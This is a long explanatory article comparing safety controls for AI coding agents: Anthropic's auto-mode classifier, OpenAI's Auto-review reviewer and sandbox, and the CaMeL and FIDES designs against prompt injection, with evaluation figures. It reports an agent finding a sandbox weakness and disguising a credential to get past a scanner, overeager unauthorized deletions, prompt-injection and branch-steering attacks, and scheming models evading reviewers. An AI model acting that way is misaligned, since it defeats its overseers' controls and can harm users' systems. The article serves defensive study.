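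Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. Before making auto mode the default, the company tried to find out how many users were reviewing actions that carefully.

### The tester study

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though the command never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic had the classifier judge the same commands.

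The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session. The testers' decline is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because every command in the study was dangerous.

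The testers weren't working on their own projects, however. A developer who could lose a week's work might read the prompts more carefully, and would also know which files mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and the study can't show which effect is larger. Only a very large difference in attention would bring 13.6% close to 89%, so the ranking seems more reliable than either figure.

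The 89% comes from a study that used only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's evidence that the classifier rarely blocks harmless work comes from the March test of an earlier version. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If the testers shared a short list, the classifier's 1,053 results represent far fewer independent tests. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to catch than overeager actions, which look like reasonable work.

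### Flagged sessions and Apollo's attacks

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. At the level of damage to a production system, such as deleted rows in a live database, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested.

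This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks, more experience or less to lose. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. With made-up flagging rates of 1% for manual sessions and 3% for auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which would make manual review slightly safer. Without the real rates, the study can't show which mode is safer overall.

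For a third test, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo retested it with further attacks that Anthropic had never received.

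Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of this improvement comes from attacks that Anthropic had already studied. On the unfamiliar attacks, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of this set, the new rate would be about 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 8%. The improvement on unfamiliar attacks therefore seems real and only a little smaller than the overall improvement. Anthropic doesn't report whether the new version also blocked more harmless actions, as usually happens when a classifier's miss rate is lowered.

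All three tests favour auto mode, and Anthropic, which sells it, ran or arranged all of them. It also commissioned a comparison with Codex on prompt injection, covered later. Apollo's retest has the best protection against bias, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to attacks it hadn't received. But the retest measures deliberate attacks, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on ordinary work.

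### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch, without Anthropic's involvement. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the agent could easily go too far. The requests covered four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. For each task, the requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they could apply to and whether they concerned production systems.

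Every request came with a fixed list of the items the user had authorized the agent to change. For example, a request might cover only the user's own stale job for a given ticket, even though colleagues had jobs with similar names. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in isolated containers and made 253 changes. A stronger Claude model judged each change against the list. A person independently checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

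| | Unauthorized changes allowed | Authorized changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Ji and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate at 73.8% to 87.4%. Some of the misses result from the tiers, because auto mode allows edits to project files without consulting the classifier. Such edits made up more than a third of the changes, and in this test they could change the state of the simulated systems. The classifier misjudged the rest. It often couldn't distinguish an authorized item from a similar one that belonged to someone else, because the information that separated them was in tool results, which it doesn't read. Anthropic accepted this limitation when it removed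 tool results from the classifier's input.

The classifier was stricter but not much more accurate when the stakes were higher. When the request concerned production systems, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, a modest gain in safety, but the share of authorized changes it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, which would have interrupted users much more often.

The test also measured whole tasks. With auto mode on, the agent completed 42 of them safely (32.8%), compared with 38 (29.7%) when the same model ran with permission checks turned off. The test ran each request only once in each mode, so the difference could be due to chance.

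Ji and colleagues stress that the 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases arose in ordinary work, whereas the stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. The simulation probably also made the gap in the second tier look larger than it is for most developers. The task of removing stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and 49 of those were edits to a project file that stood in for cloud storage. In an ordinary project, editing such a file would not delete anything from the cloud, but the gap is real for teams whose project files control live systems, as configuration files often do. Without the stored-file task, the miss rate would be 37 of 58, or about 64%.

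Anthropic has changed the classifier considerably since April 2026, so Ji and colleagues' percentages describe an early version. For example, the current rules block commands on a shared cluster that affect more than the user named, which is close to one of the situations in the test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared *Caper*, a later design, with auto mode, using a model from outside Anthropic as the classifier.

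### From research preview to default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It also stopped charging these customers for the classifier's tokens, the units of text used for billing. Companies that paid through the Enterprise plan, the API or a cloud provider could still choose whether to start sessions in auto mode while their administrators reviewed the change.

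In the announcement, Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, those using it submitted about 25% more pull requests, but the most active developers may also have been the most likely to turn it on. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms could produce the same figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10).

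Anthropic said on 22 October that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans during the following week. In Claude Code, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code start in auto mode on every plan and with every cloud provider. This wider default was in place by 12 November, when Soldani (2026) used version 2.1.322 as his reference in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

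Users and administrators can choose a default other than auto mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Sessions start in manual mode if the organization uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, or if the model is an older one that auto mode doesn't support. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

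As of version 2.1.302, unattended runs started from the command line or through Anthropic's development kit also begin in manual mode. Because nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has written a rule or program to approve it or has turned on auto mode.

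## A second agent that reviews requests to leave the sandbox: OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto mode sorts actions into tiers before its classifier reviews any of them. In OpenAI's Codex, a sandbox mostly determines which actions need review. The agent can run commands freely within the sandbox's limits on files and network access, but has to ask before exceeding them. In Auto-review mode, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user.

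Before then, Codex users could either answer frequent prompts in the default mode or choose Full Access, which removes the sandbox's limits. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue, as Anthropic does, that frequent prompts lead people to approve commands carelessly or bypass the prompts altogether. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command that begins with `python`.

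### The sandbox as a filter

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in settings for the sandbox:

| Profile | What the agent's commands can do |
|---|---|
| `:read-only` | Read files but not change them |
| `:workspace` | Also write to the project's folders and temporary folders |
| `:danger-full-access` | Anything the user's account can do, because the sandbox is off |

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the choices behind `:workspace`. The agent can edit source code without asking, but it can't change the folders that hold Codex's settings and the project's version history. It can read most files on the machine, because compilers and other tools need files from outside the project. Some of those files may contain passwords or keys, so the profile turns off network access, which stops a command from uploading what it has read.

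The operating system enforces these limits, so they work the same way every time, like a policy engine. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer handles requests of five kinds:

- shell commands that need to run with fewer restrictions
- network connections that the sandbox or a policy has blocked
- file edits outside the permitted folders
- calls to MCP tools or connected apps that need approval, because of either the tool's annotations or the user's settings
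- visits to a new website in the agent's browser.

When an agent wants to control a desktop application through the screen, Codex still asks the user.

This filter sorts actions by the access they need, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are. A command that fetches a public web page needs review, while one that deletes a week of unsaved work inside the project does not. OpenAI gives a less obvious example, in which an agent could alter a tool installed in the project folder and the user's editor might later run that tool outside the sandbox. The alteration would not trigger a review either.

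If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends that users widen the sandbox slightly, for example by adding one more folder or a rule allowing the exact command that runs the tests. It warns against broad rules, such as one allowing every command that starts with `python`. For its own employees, OpenAI adds their usual development folder to the sandbox and doesn't let them turn the sandbox off. Its internal network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

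### From request to verdict

These settings turn on Auto-review with a sandbox that lets the agent write to the project:

```toml
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"
approval_policy = "on-request"
approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"
```

The last line changes who answers requests but doesn't give the agent more access. If the approval policy were `never`, there would be no requests to review.

Suppose a user asks the agent to update the libraries that a project depends on. The agent needs to download a new version, but the sandbox blocks the network:

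1. The agent asks to run the download command outside the sandbox.
2. Codex sends the reviewer the exact request and a shortened transcript. The transcript contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.
3. The reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It can look up missing facts with read-only commands, though it rarely does.
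4. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason.

Here the user's intent covers the download, and the environment includes the project's usual source for libraries. Under the policy, the reviewer should be wary of untrusted code, and the likely impact depends on whether the command only downloads the library or also runs it. Uploading the project's settings file to a public help forum would need the same network access, but the user never asked for that and the file might contain passwords.

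The default policy covers sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and possibly irreversible destruction. The reviewer can still approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. OpenAI publishes the policy as open source. Companies can replace the part that describes their own environment, and their version takes precedence over any individual user's policy.

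### Why the agent doesn't review itself

Trębacz and colleagues separate the roles because OpenAI optimizes the working agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one action should run, so a delay in the task doesn't count against it. A separate model call also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve, since developers can give the same requests to two versions of the reviewer and compare the answers.

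Using a separate reviewer deals with the conflict of incentives, but the two agents can still make the same mistakes. In April 2026 the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. If the working agent used the same model or a closely related one, both could misunderstand the same command. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted, so a cheaper, less powerful reviewer would be less accurate.

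The reviewer also reads tool results and the agent's visible updates, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. The reviewer can therefore find out who owns a job that the agent wants to cancel, but it is exposed to an attacker's text and to the agent's mistaken claims.

### What happens after a denial

As in auto mode, the working agent receives a reason for the denial and an instruction to find a safer route, not a workaround. If it can't find one, it has to stop and ask the user. In the open-source version, according to OpenAI, Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. This limits how many versions of a request an agent can try in order to get one approved.

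A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one of the last ten denied actions. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove that the action is unsafe.

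### The snapshot of 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In manual mode, Codex would have stopped for all 720 actions that needed to leave the sandbox. With Auto-review it stopped for 3, or 240 times fewer, which fits the authors' claim of roughly 200 times fewer stops.

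Both modes use the same sandbox, so it doesn't contribute to that ratio. If d is the share of requests that the reviewer denies, and s is the share of denials that end with a question to the user, manual mode stops 1 / (d × s) times as often as Auto-review. Here d is 7/720 and s is 3/7, so the ratio is 240. This result depends on very few cases. If five of the denials had ended with a question instead of three, the ratio would have been 144. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that the proportions vary with the task, the environment and the sandbox settings.

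The sandbox keeps the number of reviews down. If the reviewer had judged all 10,000 actions and denied them at the same rate, it would have denied about 97 instead of 7.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, so fewer stops don't mean that the reviewer is safe. Suppose all seven denials were correct. If the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests, there were about eight such requests and it approved roughly one. If it catches half, there were 14 and it approved seven. The snapshot would look the same in both cases, so estimating the risk requires separate tests of what share of dangerous requests the reviewer catches.

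### The April 2026 evaluations

Trębacz and colleagues report those tests as recall, the share of dangerous cases caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three attack categories | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 90.2% denied |
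| MonitoringBench [Hard], a test on sequences of actions | 96.1% had at least one action denied |

The authors calculated the 99.1% by comparing the reviewer's decisions with users' approvals in a sample of OpenAI's internal sessions from March 2026. It suggests that the reviewer would wrongly block at most 0.9% of requests. The true rate may be lower, because users may have approved some requests they should have refused. The authors also give an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions, but that counts every action inside the sandbox as approved.

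The 99.3% covers attacks that try to run code from elsewhere, steal secrets or upload data. The lower figure of 90.2%, given in a footnote, also includes attacks that delete or tamper with data, so the reviewer must have done much worse on the additional attacks. If deletion and tampering were the only additional categories and all five were the same size, its recall on those two would be about 77%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these actions because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Some of the misses may therefore be mislabeled harmless actions.

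The MonitoringBench result uses an easier standard, because one denial anywhere in a sequence counts as a success. In real use, a denial at the tenth step doesn't prevent harm done at the fourth.

### Why the synthetic results may not carry over

OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. But whoever writes a synthetic case has a particular danger in mind, which can make the danger more obvious than it is in real overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier missed real overeager actions at about three times the rate it missed synthetic data thefts, although the two datasets also contain different kinds of harm.

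Recall also depends on the mix of cases. Recall on prompt injections fell from 99.3% to 90.2% when the authors included more categories, and nobody knows which mix matches future use. Attackers can also choose the kinds of cases the reviewer handles worst. In OpenAI's own attack exercises, both people and automated systems misled Auto-review into approving commands. The authors don't report how many cases each test contained, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

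The overeagerness and prompt-injection tests measure the reviewer's decisions, but users care about the whole system. If half of an agent's overeager actions need to leave the sandbox, a reviewer that catches 90.3% of those would stop only about 45% of the total, because it would never review the other half. The sandbox does make some unreviewed actions less harmful, for instance by keeping them off the network.

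### What a reviewer of single requests can't judge

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and that they don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check. They recommend more monitoring for this risk, including of the agent's written reasoning, which Auto-review doesn't receive.

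An honest agent can also do harm through a series of requests that each seem reasonable. Suppose a company keeps five backups of a database, and a user asks an agent to reduce storage costs. Each request to delete one old backup seems fine, but after five such requests there are none left. The reviewer might notice, because its shortened transcript includes earlier tool calls. But it runs only when the agent makes a request, and it decides on one action at a time.

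OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem while testing a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains that earlier models usually gave up when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox. It then posted its results on a public site, as the benchmark's instructions specified, although it had also been told to post them only on OpenAI's internal Slack. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox makes no request, so a reviewer at the boundary has nothing to judge. Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked therefore applies to the sandbox as much as to the reviewer.

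In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. Each step could pass on its own, but together they led to something nobody would have approved. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the scanner. OpenAI doesn't report whether Auto-review was running in either case.

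### Monitoring the whole sequence

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that checks the entire session for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, created new evaluations from the incidents, and made it easier for users to inspect the agent's actions.

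This kind of monitor can connect a blocked attempt with a later success, even if the later step looks ordinary. It would have a good chance of catching the agent that explained how it was avoiding the scanner. An agent that hid its purpose would be harder to catch, because the monitor would have to infer the plan from the actions alone. Pausing a session can't undo steps that have already run, so the monitor can supplement checks on single actions but not replace them.

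OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI doesn't give figures or a false alarm rate. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the reruns weren't an exact comparison.

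Some of the misses seem to have caused little harm partly by luck. In one, the agent tried to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, it tried to connect to other employees' machines and failed. Ideally, a check would have stopped both actions beforehand.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. In July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It said it was still adjusting the deliberately cautious first version to interrupt users less.

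### Later versions and advice to developers

OpenAI can change the reviewer's model without much notice. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that on 16 April OpenAI replaced the fixed model name `gpt-5.4` in Codex's code with a dedicated one, `codex-auto-review`. The new name doesn't show that OpenAI trained a new model, although the article treats it as a move towards specialized models. Two weeks later, Trębacz and colleagues still named GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer. But a dedicated name lets OpenAI change the model behind it, and if it does, the April results would no longer describe the reviewer in use.

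Since version 0.172.0 of Codex CLI, released on 24 November 2026, users have also been able to choose a separate approval reviewer for a single tool in a connected app. A user could, for example, answer requests from a payments tool personally and leave the rest to Auto-review. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines Auto-review with the sandbox, separate identities for agents, trusted services that manage them, and records of what they do.

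Developers who build their own agents with OpenAI's programming interface or its Agents SDK don't get Auto-review automatically. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells them to build the review into their own harness. The SDK lets a developer mark a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the SDK pauses the run and returns its saved state. The application resumes from that state once a person or a policy has approved or rejected the call. The decision can come much later, because the application can store the state.

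OpenAI gives its most detailed advice for authorized cybersecurity work, where an agent might test a client's systems for weaknesses. Before each sensitive call, the harness should compare the target, action, arguments, identity and time with the written scope of the job. A separate reviewer should receive the exact action and only the context it needs. The harness should hold ambiguous or high-risk actions for a person to decide, and should block an action if a review times out or is unavailable.

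In the Agents SDK, a check on inputs runs only for the first agent in a chain, and a check on outputs runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the first agent passes another agent a request to cancel an order, neither check examines the tool call that cancels it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

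## Keeping untrusted content out of the decision: CaMeL and Chrome's alignment critic

Auto mode and Auto-review both let the working agent read untrusted text, so an injected instruction can still redirect it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that keeps such text away from the model that chooses the actions. Chrome uses part of this idea. Its agent reads web pages, but a separate model that doesn't read them can veto the agent's actions.

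### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name, as in "show summary 1 to the user", but never reads them. An injected instruction can therefore corrupt a summary, but it can't make the privileged model call another tool.

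CaMeL turns this pattern into a program:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It then writes a program in a restricted version of Python that contains every tool call the task may need.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set form, such as an email address.
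4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers). CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny.

A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the usual rule for combining such labels. If c is computed from a and b, then

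sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

If Ana and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Chen may read another, only Bob may read a text that combines them. CaMeL's tags let a policy depend on where a value came from, which a gateway rule over tool names and arguments cannot do.

### Sending Bob the document

In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program:

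```python
notes = get_latest_meeting_notes()

address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which email address belongs to Bob?",
    notes, answer_type=EmailAddress)

title = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which document did Bob request?",
    notes, answer_type=Text)

document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has added text to the notes that leads the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program doesn't change and still sends one document to one address, but with the dual-model pattern alone, the attacker would receive the document. The CaMeL paper identified this flaw, which Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

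In CaMeL, the address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes. What happens next depends on the policy for `send_email`. Willison describes a rule that requires a trusted recipient and lets the system ask the user about anyone else. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe one that stops private data from going to someone who isn't authorized to read it. If the first rule trusts only addresses that the user typed, and the system asks the user whenever either rule fails, the results are:

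| What the notes lead the program to do | Rule on the address's source | Rule on the document's readers |
|---|---|---|
| Send the right document to Bob, who may read it | Ask the user | Send |
| Send the right document to Bob, who has no access to it yet | Ask the user | Ask the user |
| Send the right document to the attacker | Ask the user | Ask the user |
| Send the wrong document to Bob, who may read that one too | Ask the user | Send |

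Both rules stop the theft. The rule on sources also interrupts the user when nothing is wrong, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes as a false one would. The rule on readers interrupts less often, but it allows the attack in the last row, where an attacker changes the document's title in the notes and gets the wrong file sent to Bob. The rule on sources would also have allowed this attack if the user had typed Bob's address in the request.

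### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues separate the guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means a run can only follow paths in the program that the privileged model wrote from trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. The second is that the interpreter applies the policy to every tool call. If the policy is empty, only control-flow integrity remains.

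Both parts assume that the developer has correctly chosen what to trust. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's threat model counts the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. If a developer marks a shared folder as trusted even though outsiders can write to it, an attacker's text can pass as trusted data.

The guarantee also does not cover whether a text is accurate. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hotel's reviews, and one review contains an instruction to praise the hotel. The quarantined model may follow the instruction and return a false summary. The interpreter will record that the summary came from the reviews, but the user may still book a bad hotel.

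Somebody has to write a policy for each sensitive tool and keep it up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists among the design's main limitations. Policies can also be wrong. If one mistakenly lets all employees read a salary file, CaMeL will allow the agent to send the file to any of them. With a stricter policy, the user has to approve more actions, which brings back approval fatigue.

Information can also leak through the program's choices. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a supplier the word "yes" if some private notes mention a merger, and "no" otherwise. The privileged model wrote both words, so neither carries a tag from the notes, but the email still reveals what the notes contain. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags that follow only data are not enough for every plan. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by also giving each value the tags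 of any condition it depends on. The 2026 paper doesn't model strict mode, so its results don't show how well that mode works.

CaMeL defends against attackers more than against the agent's own mistakes. If a user asks for a tidy-up and the privileged model writes a program that deletes the backups, the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids the deletion. The user can at least inspect the complete program before it runs, which isn't possible with an ordinary agent.

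### Results on AgentDojo

The standard test for such defences is AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent uses tools on data that may contain injections. *AgentDojo* describes 97 tasks, such as managing email, using a bank's website and booking travel, and 629 security test cases. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences on a later version with 949 security cases. These are their figures for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

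| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Model that removes suspicious text from tool results | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The CaMeL row repeats published results, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. The comparison between rows is therefore approximate.

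CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack, its task completion rate was 29 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. Under attack, it did about as well as the undefended agent, which the injections often diverted from its task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, which fits the results under attack but not the results without one. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as ordinary tool calling.

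The language model in the last row of the table, which filters tool results, also stopped every attack and completed more tasks than CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who built the filter, conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. A score of 0% on weak attacks doesn't show whether a defence will hold against new ones. A better argument for CaMeL than its score is that its privileged model never reads an attacker's text, so the wording of an attack doesn't affect the plan. A filter has to recognize each attack, and a cleverly worded one could get past it.

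Later tests by developers of rival systems found larger drops in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Some of that loss may come from the adaptation. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of AgentDojo's 48 banking tasks (37.5%) with its policies on, and roughly twice as many with them off. The paper's own agent also completed roughly twice as many. Most of the loss on those tasks therefore came from strict policies, not from separating the two models. A real user could approve some of the blocked calls, but would be interrupted more often.

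### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before anyone knows what the data contain. This is easy for "send my last three emails to Ana" and hard for "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the list could call for any tool. Costa and colleagues define the difference. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data are d. A task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data D:

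⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Any other task is data dependent, so the planner has to learn something from the data before it can choose the right actions.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES for such tasks. Its planner chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns data that are less trusted or more confidential than what the planner has already read, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then query a quarantined model about the stored data and restrict the form of the answer.

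The form of an answer limits how much an attacker can communicate through it. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. Neither has room for an instruction such as "forward the mailbox to this address". A policy can therefore let a yes-or-no answer influence an important action while refusing free text from the same source. The attacker may still be able to turn a "no" into a "yes", and ten such answers could select among 1,024 outcomes. The developer therefore has to decide how much influence is acceptable.

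With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the injections in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Without policy checks, every planner in the comparison, including FIDES, was open to practical attacks, so hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied CaMeL's approach of planning everything in advance to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their privileged model writes a program with branches for possible situations, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice that covers the page. A quarantined model then identifies from the screen which situation applies. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. About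 half of a program went unused in any one run.

The system kept up to 57% of the performance of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The 57% means that it completed 62 of 109 tasks in at least one of five attempts. It completed 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The 109 tasks are apparently those the unprotected agent could do. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the whole history.

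Foerster and colleagues also found an attack, which they call branch steering, that still works against this design. A deceptive web page causes the quarantined model to misreport what is on the screen, so the program takes a branch that the attacker prefers. The attacker can't add an action, but a click meant for a cookie notice can land on an advertisement. They tried two defences that cross-checked the quarantined model's report against other evidence, and their attacks got past both.

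### Several agents, and plans checked in advance

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues examined systems in which one agent delegates work to others, each protected by CaMeL. If the first agent includes text from a database in its instructions to a second, the second treats the whole message as its user's request. Text that the first agent had tagged as untrusted is then treated as trusted and can change the second agent's program.

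Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the extension. The extension's added gain is small on these attacks, but it matters to anyone relying on a guarantee, since an attack on individually protected agents can work. The extension completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. All these tests used empty policies, so they measured only control-flow integrity.

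Nikolaou and colleagues deal with another limit, which is that CaMeL discovers a policy violation only when the program reaches the forbidden call. By then, the agent may have spent an hour on earlier steps or changed things that somebody has to undo. Their system, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. A rule for the example with Bob could be

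AG(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

where AG means "in every state on every path". Bob's address comes from the quarantined model, so the check fails at once and returns the path that breaks the rule. CaMeLoT passes this to the privileged model, which can try to repair the program, perhaps by looking Bob up in a trusted company directory.

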